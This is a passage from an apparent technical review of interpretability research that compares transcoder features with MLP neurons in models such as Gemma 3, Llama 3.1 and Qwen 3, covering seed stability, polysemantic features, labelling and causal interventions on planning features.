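The dictionary shares are low partly because the dictionary is large. The Gemma 3 4B transcoder has 262,144 features per layer, so if each half-neuron had exactly one copy, neuron features would make up only 7.8 percent of the dictionary. But they fire over ten times as often as other features on average, so they matter more than their share suggests.

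In Shabalin and Piotrowski's attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which kept the 25 most influential features per token, neuron features made up 15 percent of the nodes in the first third of the layers, 29 percent in the middle third and 56 percent in the last. If a path takes one node from each third, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are neuron features is only 0.15 × 0.29 × 0.56 ≈ 2 percent. Nearly every circuit that starts at the prompt's tokens would then depend on at least one feature that isn't a neuron feature.

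### How the features respond to small changes

Olah proposed training transcoders to match the Jacobian of the MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian to examine transcoders that others had already trained. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature f,

    J_TC(x) = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ

so it is easy to calculate for any subset of the features. On Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the MLP layer's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3. All the other features together reached only about 0.05.

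The result for neuron features is unsurprising. The layer's Jacobian is itself a sum of terms from its neurons, and the definition selects features that resemble those terms. The low value for the others is more informative, because a feature doesn't have to copy a single neuron to do well. Suppose two active neurons copy x1 to y1 and x2 to y2:

    both neurons     copy of the first     combination of both
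       1  0                1  0                  1  1
       0  1                0  0                  1  1

The copy and the combination each have a similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the Jacobian of the two neurons. If the other transcoder features were combinations of this kind, the test should have detected them.

Sparsity can't explain the low scores either. In late layers, the same number of the layer's own most active neurons, without any training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder, and the best possible matrix of that rank would score only slightly higher. The other features still have some relation to the layer's Jacobian, since their similarity of 0.05 is well above the 0.0004 or so that two random matrices of this size would typically have.

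The Jacobian describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. A feature may correctly predict the effect of changing a whole word because it switches on and off at the right times, yet still have the wrong slope at a given point. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not test larger interventions and that they measured Jacobians only for transcoders with the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold.

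### Training twice with different seeds

If a feature reflects something in the model, it should reappear when the sparse autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that features often don't reappear. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 percent of their features.

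Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had one with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7. In a transcoder with 262,144 features that keeps the 64 largest activations, about 20,400 features recurred, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. 89 percent of the neuron features recurred, compared with about 3 percent of the others. Widening the transcoder to a million features raised the number that recurred only to 22,000.

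However, 67,000 features recurred in a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width, which had only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 recurring features, a fifth of the dictionary, are therefore not neuron features. The activation function seems to cause much of the difference, since a top-k transcoder trained with the same software had only 28,000 recurring features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the JumpReLU features. Their claim that most reliably learned features are neuron features thus depends on how the transcoder was trained, and the Gemma 3 transcoders in their other tests use JumpReLU.

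### Features that stay near their random start

Few features recur in top-k transcoders partly because many barely change during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the random starting weights of two such transcoders and compared them with the weights after 15,000 training steps. The encoders of neuron features had turned almost completely away from their starting directions. For the other features, the median similarity to the starting direction was 0.48, and for many it was above 0.8. In the one JumpReLU transcoder they checked, most features that still fired had turned considerably, whether or not they matched a neuron.

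This makes the top-k seed test less informative than it looks. Suppose both runs learn the same direction for a feature, but the feature's encoder also keeps a similarity of s to its random start, which is different in each run. The two encoders then have a similarity of about 1 − s². If s is 0.48, their similarity is 0.77 and the feature counts as recurring, but if s is 0.6, their similarity is 0.64 and it does not. Some features may therefore fail the test because their encoders kept too much of the random start, even though both runs learned the same direction.

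A feature may also fail to recur because two runs represent the same structure with different axes. In three dimensions, for example, one run might learn the three coordinate axes and another might learn a feature along (1, 1, 1). That feature's similarity to each axis is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, below the threshold, even though its direction is exactly the sum of the three axes.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in sparse autoencoders. They trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, differing only in the random seed. Features that almost never recurred across runs still lay in a lower-dimensional subspace that did recur. But removing many of these unstable features changed the model's prediction loss only modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable features raised it much more. If transcoders behave similarly,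 a group of unstable features may represent something real in the model, but its division into individual features, which become the nodes of a circuit, would be arbitrary.

The choice of starting weights can greatly change the dictionary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions, with a little noise, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Evidently the two dictionaries score about the same on the training objective, though they would give quite different circuits.

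Another experiment used a task with an exact solution, training new gated MLPs to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A network with as many neurons as the original left only 2.3 percent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, but 27 percent of the original neurons had no match in it. A network with an eighth as many neurons matched fewer than 1 percent of the originals and still reproduced about 85 percent of the variance. Low error is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the original units, and a missing match is weak evidence against any individual feature.

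### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

If neuron features carry most of what a transcoder shares with its MLP layer, one might do without the transcoder and use the neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active half-neurons at each token, often 64 of them, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this alone works badly and reconstructs the layer's output worse than a constant would. They therefore passed the pruned output y through a trained linear map, the same for every token:

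    ŷ = W y + b

With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, despite their worse reconstruction. The pattern was similar in other models.

This comparison favours the neurons because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct their own layer. Some transcoders might also improve with the same extra training.

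A comparison among the neuron methods avoids this problem. Adding more corrections, trained in the same way, reduced the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence. Some of what a transcoder gains in reconstruction may likewise make no difference to the model's predictions. Of two transcoders that each kept 32 active features, the one that started from neuron directions left more variance unexplained than the ordinary one (20.9 percent against 19.5 percent) but had a lower KL divergence (1.16 against 1.29).

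In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons had lower replacement scores than Google's Gemma 3 transcoders, but not lower than top-k transcoders.

### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Earlier work traced the addition of two numbers in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, which write into a subspace of only 16 dimensions. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94 percent to 23.6 percent.

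Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that write into the same subspace in three transcoders for this layer. They found the most, 87, in a transcoder with about 131,000 features. Sixty-three of these have decoders that closely match one of the 28 neurons. These 63 features also tend to fire on the same pairs of numbers as the neurons they match, with an average correlation of 0.78. The other 24 match less well, and only 10 of them fired on any of the addition prompts.

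The researchers then subtracted the features' contributions from the output of the real MLP layer:

| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matching features | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The paper's main text attributes the fall to 30.6 percent to neuron features, but this figure comes from removing all 87 features. Removing only the 63 closely matching features lowered the result by 19 percentage points. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had no effect. But removing them together with the 63 lowered the result by a further 45 points, so the table doesn't support this explanation very well.

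Removing a group of features that contributes to the correct answer may not reduce accuracy unless another group is removed too. Suppose the correct sum leads the next-best answer by 5 points, and removing the closely matching features lowers that lead by 4 points, while removing the others lowers it by 2. The correct sum stays ahead if either group is removed, but falls behind by 1 point if both are. There is still better evidence that the closely matching features describe the mechanism, because they also fire when the neurons do. For the other 24, the experiment shows only that the directions they write in can affect the answer.

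### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from neurons, without using learned features. It argues that neurons had looked like poor units for circuits partly because earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons more natural units of the layer than the entries of its output.

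Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". When they held all the neurons outside a circuit at their average activations, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of this preference. Holding those 200 at their averages instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features needed a similar number of units. The experiment did not include transcoders.

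A list of 200 neurons is still hard to read as a circuit. When the researchers selected edges instead of neurons, they needed about 100,000 to preserve just over 80 percent of the effect. They list the number of neurons as a limitation and call for better ways to group them.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones. These 23 fell into the same groups that researchers had earlier found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

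This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, because the researchers intervened on the model's own units rather than on a transcoder, whose mechanism could differ from the model's. The close agreement with the earlier groups is less convincing, since the researchers knew those groups when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. Like transcoder graphs, their attribution method freezes attention patterns.

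### Neuron alignment in cross-layer transcoders

For the two cross-layer transcoders, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much each feature writes to later layers. If a feature reads at layer ℓ and has a decoder vector d_m for each layer m from ℓ onwards, the measure is

    Σ_{m > ℓ} ‖d_m‖²  /  Σ_{m ≥ ℓ} ‖d_m‖²

A feature that writes equally strongly to its own layer and four later ones has a value of 0.8. Most features without a matching neuron had higher values, while a separate group of neuron-aligned features in late layers had values around 0.5. In every layer examined, features whose encoders matched a neuron more closely tended to write less to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93.

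Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. The result fits the shortcuts that Lange's team found in the Boolean model, but it also fits a harmless explanation. A feature that replaces similar features in ten successive layers has to write to all ten, and its encoder may be a compromise between neurons in several of them. Comparing weights can't distinguish the two explanations, but cutting the connection between the layers could.

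### What speaks for transcoders

Transcoders fare better in comparisons with sparse autoencoders than in comparisons with neurons. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use the explanation to judge which texts activate the feature. For Pythia-160M with 32 active features, transcoders scored 78.7 percent on this test and autoencoders scored 70.2 percent. The explanations of transcoder features also worked better for weak activations. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiments, where the correct features were known, transcoders outperformed autoencoders across two sparsity levels, several training variants and three seeds.

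Both results are consistent with the neuron comparison, because a feature can be easy to explain without being a unit of the original computation, and comparing transcoders with autoencoders is different from comparing them with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested eight models on 113 classification tasks. In every model, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best single transcoder feature. But transcoders have features for some narrow concepts, such as particular word pairs, that single neurons do not represent cleanly.

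The evidence also comes from a limited range of models. All the open transcoders in the study imitate dense models that have 1 to 27 billion parameters and lack the chat training most deployed models receive. Many of the strongest open models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one layer of such a model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, and found copies of only about a quarter of the layer's neurons. Such a layer can have over 130,000 neurons, so they see little reason to use transcoders on it.

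### Circuits that run through the other features

A circuit may be correct even if it runs through features that match no neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, when a feature of Google's transcoder fired, the neuron most similar to it was among the 128 most active 63 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Most of these features match no neuron, so many of the unmatched ones probably still depend on the layer's neurons, perhaps on several at once.

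Such a circuit does not show that the MLP layer computes the feature from the inputs in the graph. To test this, as with MLP 10 in the greater-than task, one would have to change the layer's input and check whether the layer's output along the decoder vector changes as the edges predict. Rebuilding the graph with a transcoder trained from another seed would also help, if one compares groups of features as well as individual ones.

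Comparing the weights of late-layer features with those of the neurons is an easy first step because it requires no text or interventions. It could have helped assess the two explanations of the MIT licence. If the verb features in layers 22 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B closely match single neurons, they are unlikely to be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. Similarly, if MLP 10 of GPT-2 small has neurons that read and write in the same directions as the greater-than features for ranges of years, this would favour those features over the single-year features of an equally accurate transcoder.

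## Why a feature for "red" can fire in unrelated contexts

A transcoder feature may combine several neurons even if it matches no single one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found an example in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, on a prompt to translate "красное", a Russian word for "red".

### Three neurons and two features

The model correctly predicts "red", although none of the three neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski single out responds only to red. Neuron 7405, which has an activation of 8.00 on the Russian word, fires on various colour words and on the word "color" itself. Neuron 5039, at 5.31, fires on "red" but also on "transparent". Neuron 10102, at 1.40, fires on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". Edges in the attribution graph and ablations indicate that neurons 7405 and 5039 together push the model towards "red".

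In a graph from Google's transcoder, the only features related to these neurons are close copies of them. The copy of neuron 5039 fires on both "red" and "transparent", as the neuron does. But a transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves has two features that match no neuron and have only the word "red" among their strongest examples. Each one's decoder vector is roughly a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors:

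    feature 28197 ≈ 0.68 n5039 + 0.38 n7405 + 0.15 n10100 + 0.09 n4137
    feature 29081 ≈ 0.49 n5039 + 0.40 n7405 + 0.21 n10102 + 0.18 n10100

Neuron 10100 fires on "rid", "rig" and "rip", and neuron 4137 fires on the letter R. The sums have cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78 with the decoder vectors, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for neuron 5039 alone. The best four neurons would reach only about 0.2 for a random direction, so chance can't explain the fit. But the sums leave 28 and 39 percent of the vectors' squared length unexplained.

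A feature that combines the inputs to several neurons can be more selective than any of those neurons. Suppose a feature adds the inputs to neurons 5039 and 7405 and fires only if the total exceeds 6. "Red" contributes 5 to each neuron, so the total is 10 and the feature fires. "Transparent" contributes 5 only to neuron 5039, and "blue" contributes 5 only to neuron 7405, so the feature doesn't fire for either word.

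The decoder vectors show what the features write, but not when they fire. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore took the 4,096 strongest activations of neuron 5039 and arranged them by similarity. The contexts formed clusters for "red", "transparent"/"clear", "display", "visible", "appear" and "redirect". Among these contexts, feature 29081 fired only on "red".

The researchers call this preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity. The evidence comes from one prompt, and the two "red" features fire on the same word, so the transcoder has not found a single unit for red. A wider test suggests that such combinations may be common. In 75 percent of the cases where a feature of Google's transcoder fired in layer 22, at least one of its second to fourth most similar neurons was among the 128 most active, far more often than chance would predict.

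However, separating a neuron's meanings doesn't require a transcoder. For 50 random neurons in the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped each neuron's contexts and asked a language model to assign a new context to one of two groups. The language model chose correctly 93.7 percent of the time with groups from a transcoder's features and 93.3 percent with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method.

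### Overlapping directions

Even a feature that has learned "red" well can fire on something else because of interference. Its encoder vector responds to any input that points partly in its direction. Suppose the vector has length 1 and the feature subtracts a threshold of 1 before the ReLU. Red is present at strength 5, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the encoder vector, and on another text an unrelated concept is present at the same strength with a similarity of 0.3:

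    red:                 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5
    unrelated concept:   5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5

Raising the threshold to 2 would stop the feature from firing on the unrelated concept, but also on a faint red of strength 2, which supplies only 1.8. Several concepts can also activate the feature together. At strength 3, two concepts with a similarity of 0.3 supply 0.9 each. Neither passes the original threshold of 1 alone, but their sum of 1.8 does, giving an activation of 0.8.

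If the unrelated concept is ten times as common as red, it causes ten of every eleven firings. But a list of the feature's strongest activations would contain only examples of red, because the feature activates at 3.5 on red and at 0.5 on the unrelated concept.

Two directions in Gemma's residual stream would rarely have a similarity of 0.3 by chance. But many small overlaps can add up to that much, and the directions of related concepts may overlap more.

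Weak activations seem harder to explain. Paulo and colleagues divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups, from strongest to weakest, and found that explanations were less accurate for the weaker groups. Both interference and an overly narrow label would produce this pattern, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

### Copied neurons and merged concepts

Raising the threshold does not help when both meanings activate a feature strongly, as with the copy of neuron 5039. In that case, the transcoder has reproduced a polysemantic neuron from the model. Copies of neurons make up about half of the active features in the late layers of many transcoders, so this problem could affect many circuits, depending on how many of the copied neurons have mixed meanings at high activations.

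A transcoder with too few features can also mix concepts in one feature itself. Suppose it has one feature left for two equally common concepts that never occur together. Each concept should add a vector of length 1 to the output, and the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the feature serves only one concept, the squared error is 0 for that concept and 1 for the other, an average of 0.5. If it fires on both and writes the average of the two vectors, the squared error is 0.25 for each concept.

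Merging therefore halves the error here, but it also makes the feature active twice as often, which adds to the sparsity penalty. If the vectors were at right angles, the average error would be 0.5 with or without merging, so merging is most attractive for concepts that have similar effects on the output, even if they don't look similar in the text.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in the small MLPs they trained to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron 4300 of the original layer fires on the opening bracket of an aside. A network with a quarter as many neurons had no close match for it, but had a unit for em dashes that pushed the output in the directions of neuron 4300 and several other original neurons. Neuron 4300 was among the original layer's 32 most active neurons on 87 of the 100 tokens where this unit fired most strongly.

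A narrow transcoder has the same shortage of units as these small networks, which were not transcoders themselves. In layer 22, transcoders with about 32,000 features had a close match for the output vectors of 78 percent of the neurons, compared with 93 percent for those with about 262,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer they imitate.

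### Features that fall silent and features that never do

More features bring a different problem, called feature absorption. Suppose a transcoder has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But if the decoder vector of the "lion" feature also includes what the general feature would add to the output, the transcoder can produce the same output with one active feature instead of two. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training may result in a general feature that doesn't fire on "lion".

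If a "lion" feature absorbs the role of a general feature for words starting with L, a graph for a prompt about lions would contain no feature for the initial L, even if the model uses that information. Absorption can also make the general feature look polysemantic. If specific features replace a general colour feature on "red", "blue" and "green", the colour feature might fire only on remaining words such as "beige", "faded" and "painted".

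It is unclear how common absorption is in transcoders. Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption of first-letter features in transcoders as in sparse autoencoders, although their measurements were noisy. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that absorption does not appear in their transcoders by default, but that some training changes can induce it.

Some features fire almost everywhere. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 45 of 40,960 active features, about 0.1 percent, fired on every token of the corpus it analyses. Though few, these features could appear in any graph. They act partly like a constant, but if their strength varies, they may also carry information that a list of the contexts in which they fire would not reveal.

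The same paper found that only 4 features fired on a single token and 51.4 percent fired on between 21 and 100 different tokens, and it concludes that monosemantic features are rare. These counts are weak evidence for that, since a feature with one meaning can fire on many tokens. A feature for cities should fire on "Paris", "Lagos" and dozens of other names.

### What the strongest examples hide

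Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Hanna and Ameisen did this by hand for their Qwen 3 transcoders. The method works well for a feature with one dominant meaning, but it can't reveal meanings that appear only at lower activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to measure how much the choice of examples matters. They gave a language model ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then had it match a further excerpt to one of the two units. When the excerpts came from the strongest activations, neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, one from each tenth, the neurons' scores fell noticeably relative to the features' scores.

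The advantage of transcoder features over neurons thus appears mainly below the top of the activation range, where people usually don't look when labelling features. But a feature could pass the sorting test without being monosemantic. For example, a feature that fires on both "red" and "transparent" is easy to tell apart from one that fires on court cases.

In another test, they started from the concept instead of the unit. They collected 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", and searched the first six layers for the single unit that best detected each phrase. The unit had to distinguish the phrase from texts that contained only one of its words. They then checked whether the unit's strongest example in a large sample of web text contained the phrase.

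On Gemma 3 4B, the strongest example contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of the phrases with transcoder features and for 0.0 percent with neurons. In layer 0, the best neuron was still more active on a text with the phrase than on one without it 89 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the best transcoder feature. But the neurons fired even more strongly on something else, so a label based on the strongest example would have left the phrase out. The same was true of the transcoder features for the remaining quarter of the phrases.

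The result also depends heavily on the transcoder. With an ordinary top-k transcoder on Qwen 3 4B, the strongest example contained the phrase only 2.6 percent of the time. With a Matryoshka transcoder, which is also trained to work with only the first part of its dictionary, the figure was 21.7 percent. The two detected the phrases about equally well, so transcoders with similar detection scores can have very different strongest examples.

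### Ratings by people and by language models

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 transcoder features by hand and found a clear pattern in 41. They relied on the examples that activated each feature most strongly, so the ratings don't show that a feature has only one meaning. Just 6 of the 41 seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 16 of the 38 interpretable autoencoder features, so the transcoder's good result was not due to an unusual number of simple token detectors.

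The automated scores from 2025 are a stricter test because Paulo and colleagues used examples from the whole range both to write the explanations and to score them. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M with 32 active features.

| Test | Task for the language model | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide from the explanation whether a text activates the feature | 78.7% | 70.2% |
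| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| Simulation | Predict how strongly each token activates it (1 is a perfect correlation) | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Transcoders with an added linear connection scored 79 to 84 percent on detection in four models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, so the result is not limited to one small model.

Features with these scores could still be polysemantic. Half of the texts in the detection test activate the feature and half do not, so guessing would score 50 percent. If the language model correctly rejected every text that doesn't activate the feature, a score of 78.7 percent would mean it missed 43 percent of those that do. It might have missed them because the feature has a second meaning, because the explanation is poor, or because the language model made an error.

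### A wrong label in a correct graph

A wrong label does not change the edges in a circuit, because an edge depends only on the feature's activation and the weights. Suppose a researcher labels the copy of neuron 5039 "red". On the Russian prompt, its activation is 5 and its dot product with a later feature is 0.4, so the edge is 2.0. On a prompt about a transparent window, its activation is also 5, so the edge is again 2.0. Both edges are correct, but a reader of the second graph would conclude that the model is processing the colour red.

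An intervention on the Russian prompt would not expose the mistake, because suppressing the feature should make "red" less likely whether the feature represents red alone or both red and transparent. Distinguishing the two requires a different prompt, such as one that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "transparent". If the feature fires there, "red" is too narrow a label.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* describes per-layer transcoders as learning a "sparse, monosemantic decomposition" of each MLP layer and tests features by changing their activations. Such a test can show that a feature matters for a memory task, but it can show that a particular concept matters only if the feature's label is accurate.

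### Grouping features by hand

Most published diagrams show groups of features, often called supernodes. Grouping adds another judgement, because someone has to decide which features represent the same concept. It can also hide the effects of individual features. If one feature in a "red" group adds 1.5 to a later feature and another subtracts 1.2, the group's edge is only 0.3. Suppressing the whole group would then have little effect, although suppressing either feature alone would have a larger one.

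Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that earlier researchers grouped features by hand, so it was unclear what makes a good group. They propose that a group's members should play similar roles and should not have opposing effects on the output. They tested several clustering methods on neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using questions about state capitals. When a standard method sorted the neurons into 16 groups, in 14.4 percent of the pairs within groups the two neurons pushed every candidate next word in opposite directions. Their own method reduced this to 0.1 percent, but a person still has to choose the number of groups.

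Fully annotating an attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated this work for per-layer transcoders on Gemma 2 2B. A language model labelled each feature using five examples that activate it and the words it most promotes or suppresses, then sorted the labels into groups. They compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs.

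In one test, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a described group. It succeeded 66.6 percent of the time for the groups made by people and 80.8 percent for automatically made groups of similar size. In a second test, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate a member of the group, and it scored almost the same for both (81.8 and 81.7 percent).

The first test mostly measures whether the labels within a group resemble one another. Automatic groups have an advantage because the method formed them from labels of the same kind. If a label omits a second meaning, the group can score well and still be misleading.

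The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. Changing the strength of these groups changed the probability of the right answer as expected. But on arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the known structure. For example, the label "numbers" may fit every feature in an addition circuit without identifying which one handles the last digit.

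### One function behind several contexts

A feature can also look polysemantic because its label describes where it fires instead of what it does. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a cross-layer transcoder feature that seemed to respond to the word "is" on the original prompt. On a set of related prompts, its activity followed a different pattern, and the paper concludes that the feature promotes the word "capital". Such a feature may fire in contexts that have little in common except the word that could come next.

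Labels based on short excerpts are especially likely to miss the earlier tokens that make a feature fire. Arora and colleagues calculated how much each earlier token contributed to the activation of 128 neurons per layer. The preceding eight tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. *ADAG* therefore describes neurons by the tokens that drive them and the next words they promote, even when those tokens and words are far from where the neuron fires.

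To compare the labels, the researchers had a language model use each one to predict a group's effects on the next word. Predictions from human labels had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true effects, compared with 0.81 for automatic labels. For predictions of which tokens drive the group, human and automatic labels did about equally well (0.78 and 0.77). The comparison favours the automatic labels because the method writes several candidates and keeps the one that scores best. Still, the results fit the suspicion that people describe a unit's inputs better than its effects.

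The neurons in the "red" example may be less mixed than they seem. Neuron 7405 responds to colours in general, which is a single broad concept. Neuron 10102 fires on "красное", which sounds nothing like "red", so it may be responding to the English word the model is about to predict. It could help select words with a certain sound or spelling. Neuron 5039 fires on "transparent", "visible", "display" and "appear", which, like "red", relate to how things look.

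It is easy to invent a common theme for a list of examples after seeing them, so "visual appearance" needs to be tested on new cases. If it is the right explanation, neuron 5039 should also fire on words such as "shiny" and "blurry", and affect the model's predictions in a similar way there. The neuron also fires on "redirect", which begins with "red" but has nothing to do with appearance, so the theme leaves at least one of its contexts unexplained.

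## Causal claims about planning and memory in Qwen 3

Even an accurately labeled attribution graph doesn't show that its features affect what the model does. Researchers test this by changing the features and observing the output. Two 2026 studies rely on such interventions, using per-layer transcoders on Qwen 3 models of several sizes. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the models plan a word before they write it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* asks which step failed when a model that keeps notes about a user gives a wrong answer.

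### A plan for "accountant"

The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the word after that is "accountant", so the right article depends on a word the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning).

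Showing that a model plans a later word takes more than predicting that word from its activations. For some models, a small classifier could predict fairly well from the activations which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from another prompt, the model switched to that prompt's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

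The main test has 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". All the models were right on more than 80 percent of the "a" cases. Among the five models with transcoders, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did as well on "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar test with "is" and "are", small models still gave the correct number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the answer but did not adapt the verb to it.

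In the 14B model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote words beginning with "acc". These in turn activate features that promote the article "an".

### One intervention, step by step

Suppose one of the "accountant" features has an activation of 2.0 on the last word of the prompt. To set it to zero, a researcher would:

1. Run the original model up to the feature's layer and let the real MLP layer compute its output.
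2. Subtract the old activation from the new one, which gives 0 − 2.0 = −2.0.
3. Multiply the feature's decoder vector d by −2.0 and add the result to the MLP layer's output at that token.
4. Let the remaining layers run and compare the probability of "an" with its value in the unchanged run.

To multiply the activation by five instead, one would raise it from 2.0 to 10.0 and so add 8.0 · d.

The transcoder supplies only the vector that the researcher adds, here −2.0 · d. The real MLP layer may not have written exactly 2.0 · d. If it wrote 1.5 · d, then −0.5 · d remains after the intervention, so "setting the feature to zero" makes the layer's contribution along d negative.

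If "an" becomes less likely, the experiment shows that adding this vector at this layer, token and strength affects the output. It does not show that the MLP layer computes the feature from the inputs in the graph, because everything before that layer is the same in both runs. For example, subtracting Olah's datapoint feature has exactly the predicted effect even though the feature's mechanism is wrong. The experiment also doesn't rule out routes to "an" that bypass this feature.

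A per-layer feature writes to one MLP layer, so there is only one place to add the vector. A cross-layer feature writes to several, so researchers have to choose a range of layers. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the MLP layers within that range cannot respond to the change. If the range includes the features that would normally pass the effect on, part of the effect is lost.

### Removing and strengthening the plan

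Hanna and Ameisen chose planning features by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active on the last token, and it had to promote the planned word (or its beginning) or have that word in 5 of its 10 strongest examples. They set these features to zero on prompts where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had chosen the wrong one.

Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither had much effect when the right answer was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the model's default and only "an" requires a plan.

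When a model is already right, almost any change can only make it worse, so the researchers also changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help. This is good evidence that the planning features' directions matter, but the comparison matched only the number of features, not the size of the change. Multiplying by five adds 16 · d for a feature with an activation of 4, but only 4 · d for one with an activation of 1. Adding random vectors of the same length as the changes to the planning features would have been a fairer control.

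Multiplying an inactive feature by five also has no effect, because its activation is zero. The two smallest models had very few active planning features on the "an" prompts, so this experiment can't show whether the same directions would work in them. The 4B and 8B models had many such features active when they succeeded and far fewer when they failed, so their failures may be partly due to a plan that did not become active.

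The "accountant" features might also raise the probability of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying did harm as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore pass through later computation, as it does in the graph. This result supports the circuit more strongly than the overall effect does, but holding all the other features fixed at once doesn't show which later features matter.

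A similar comparison can reveal steps missing from the graph. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the choice depends on the noun. In graphs for ten Chinese sentences, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned nouns but often none for the specific measure word. Replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the expected measure word in 20 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the model. When they allowed only direct effects, this happened about half as often. The later MLP layers therefore probably contain steps that the transcoders miss.

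### Rhymes planned forward but not backward

The researchers also had the models complete rhyming couplets, which the 14B model managed about 60 percent of the time. In its circuit, features for the approaching end of a line become active late in the second line. They make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme.

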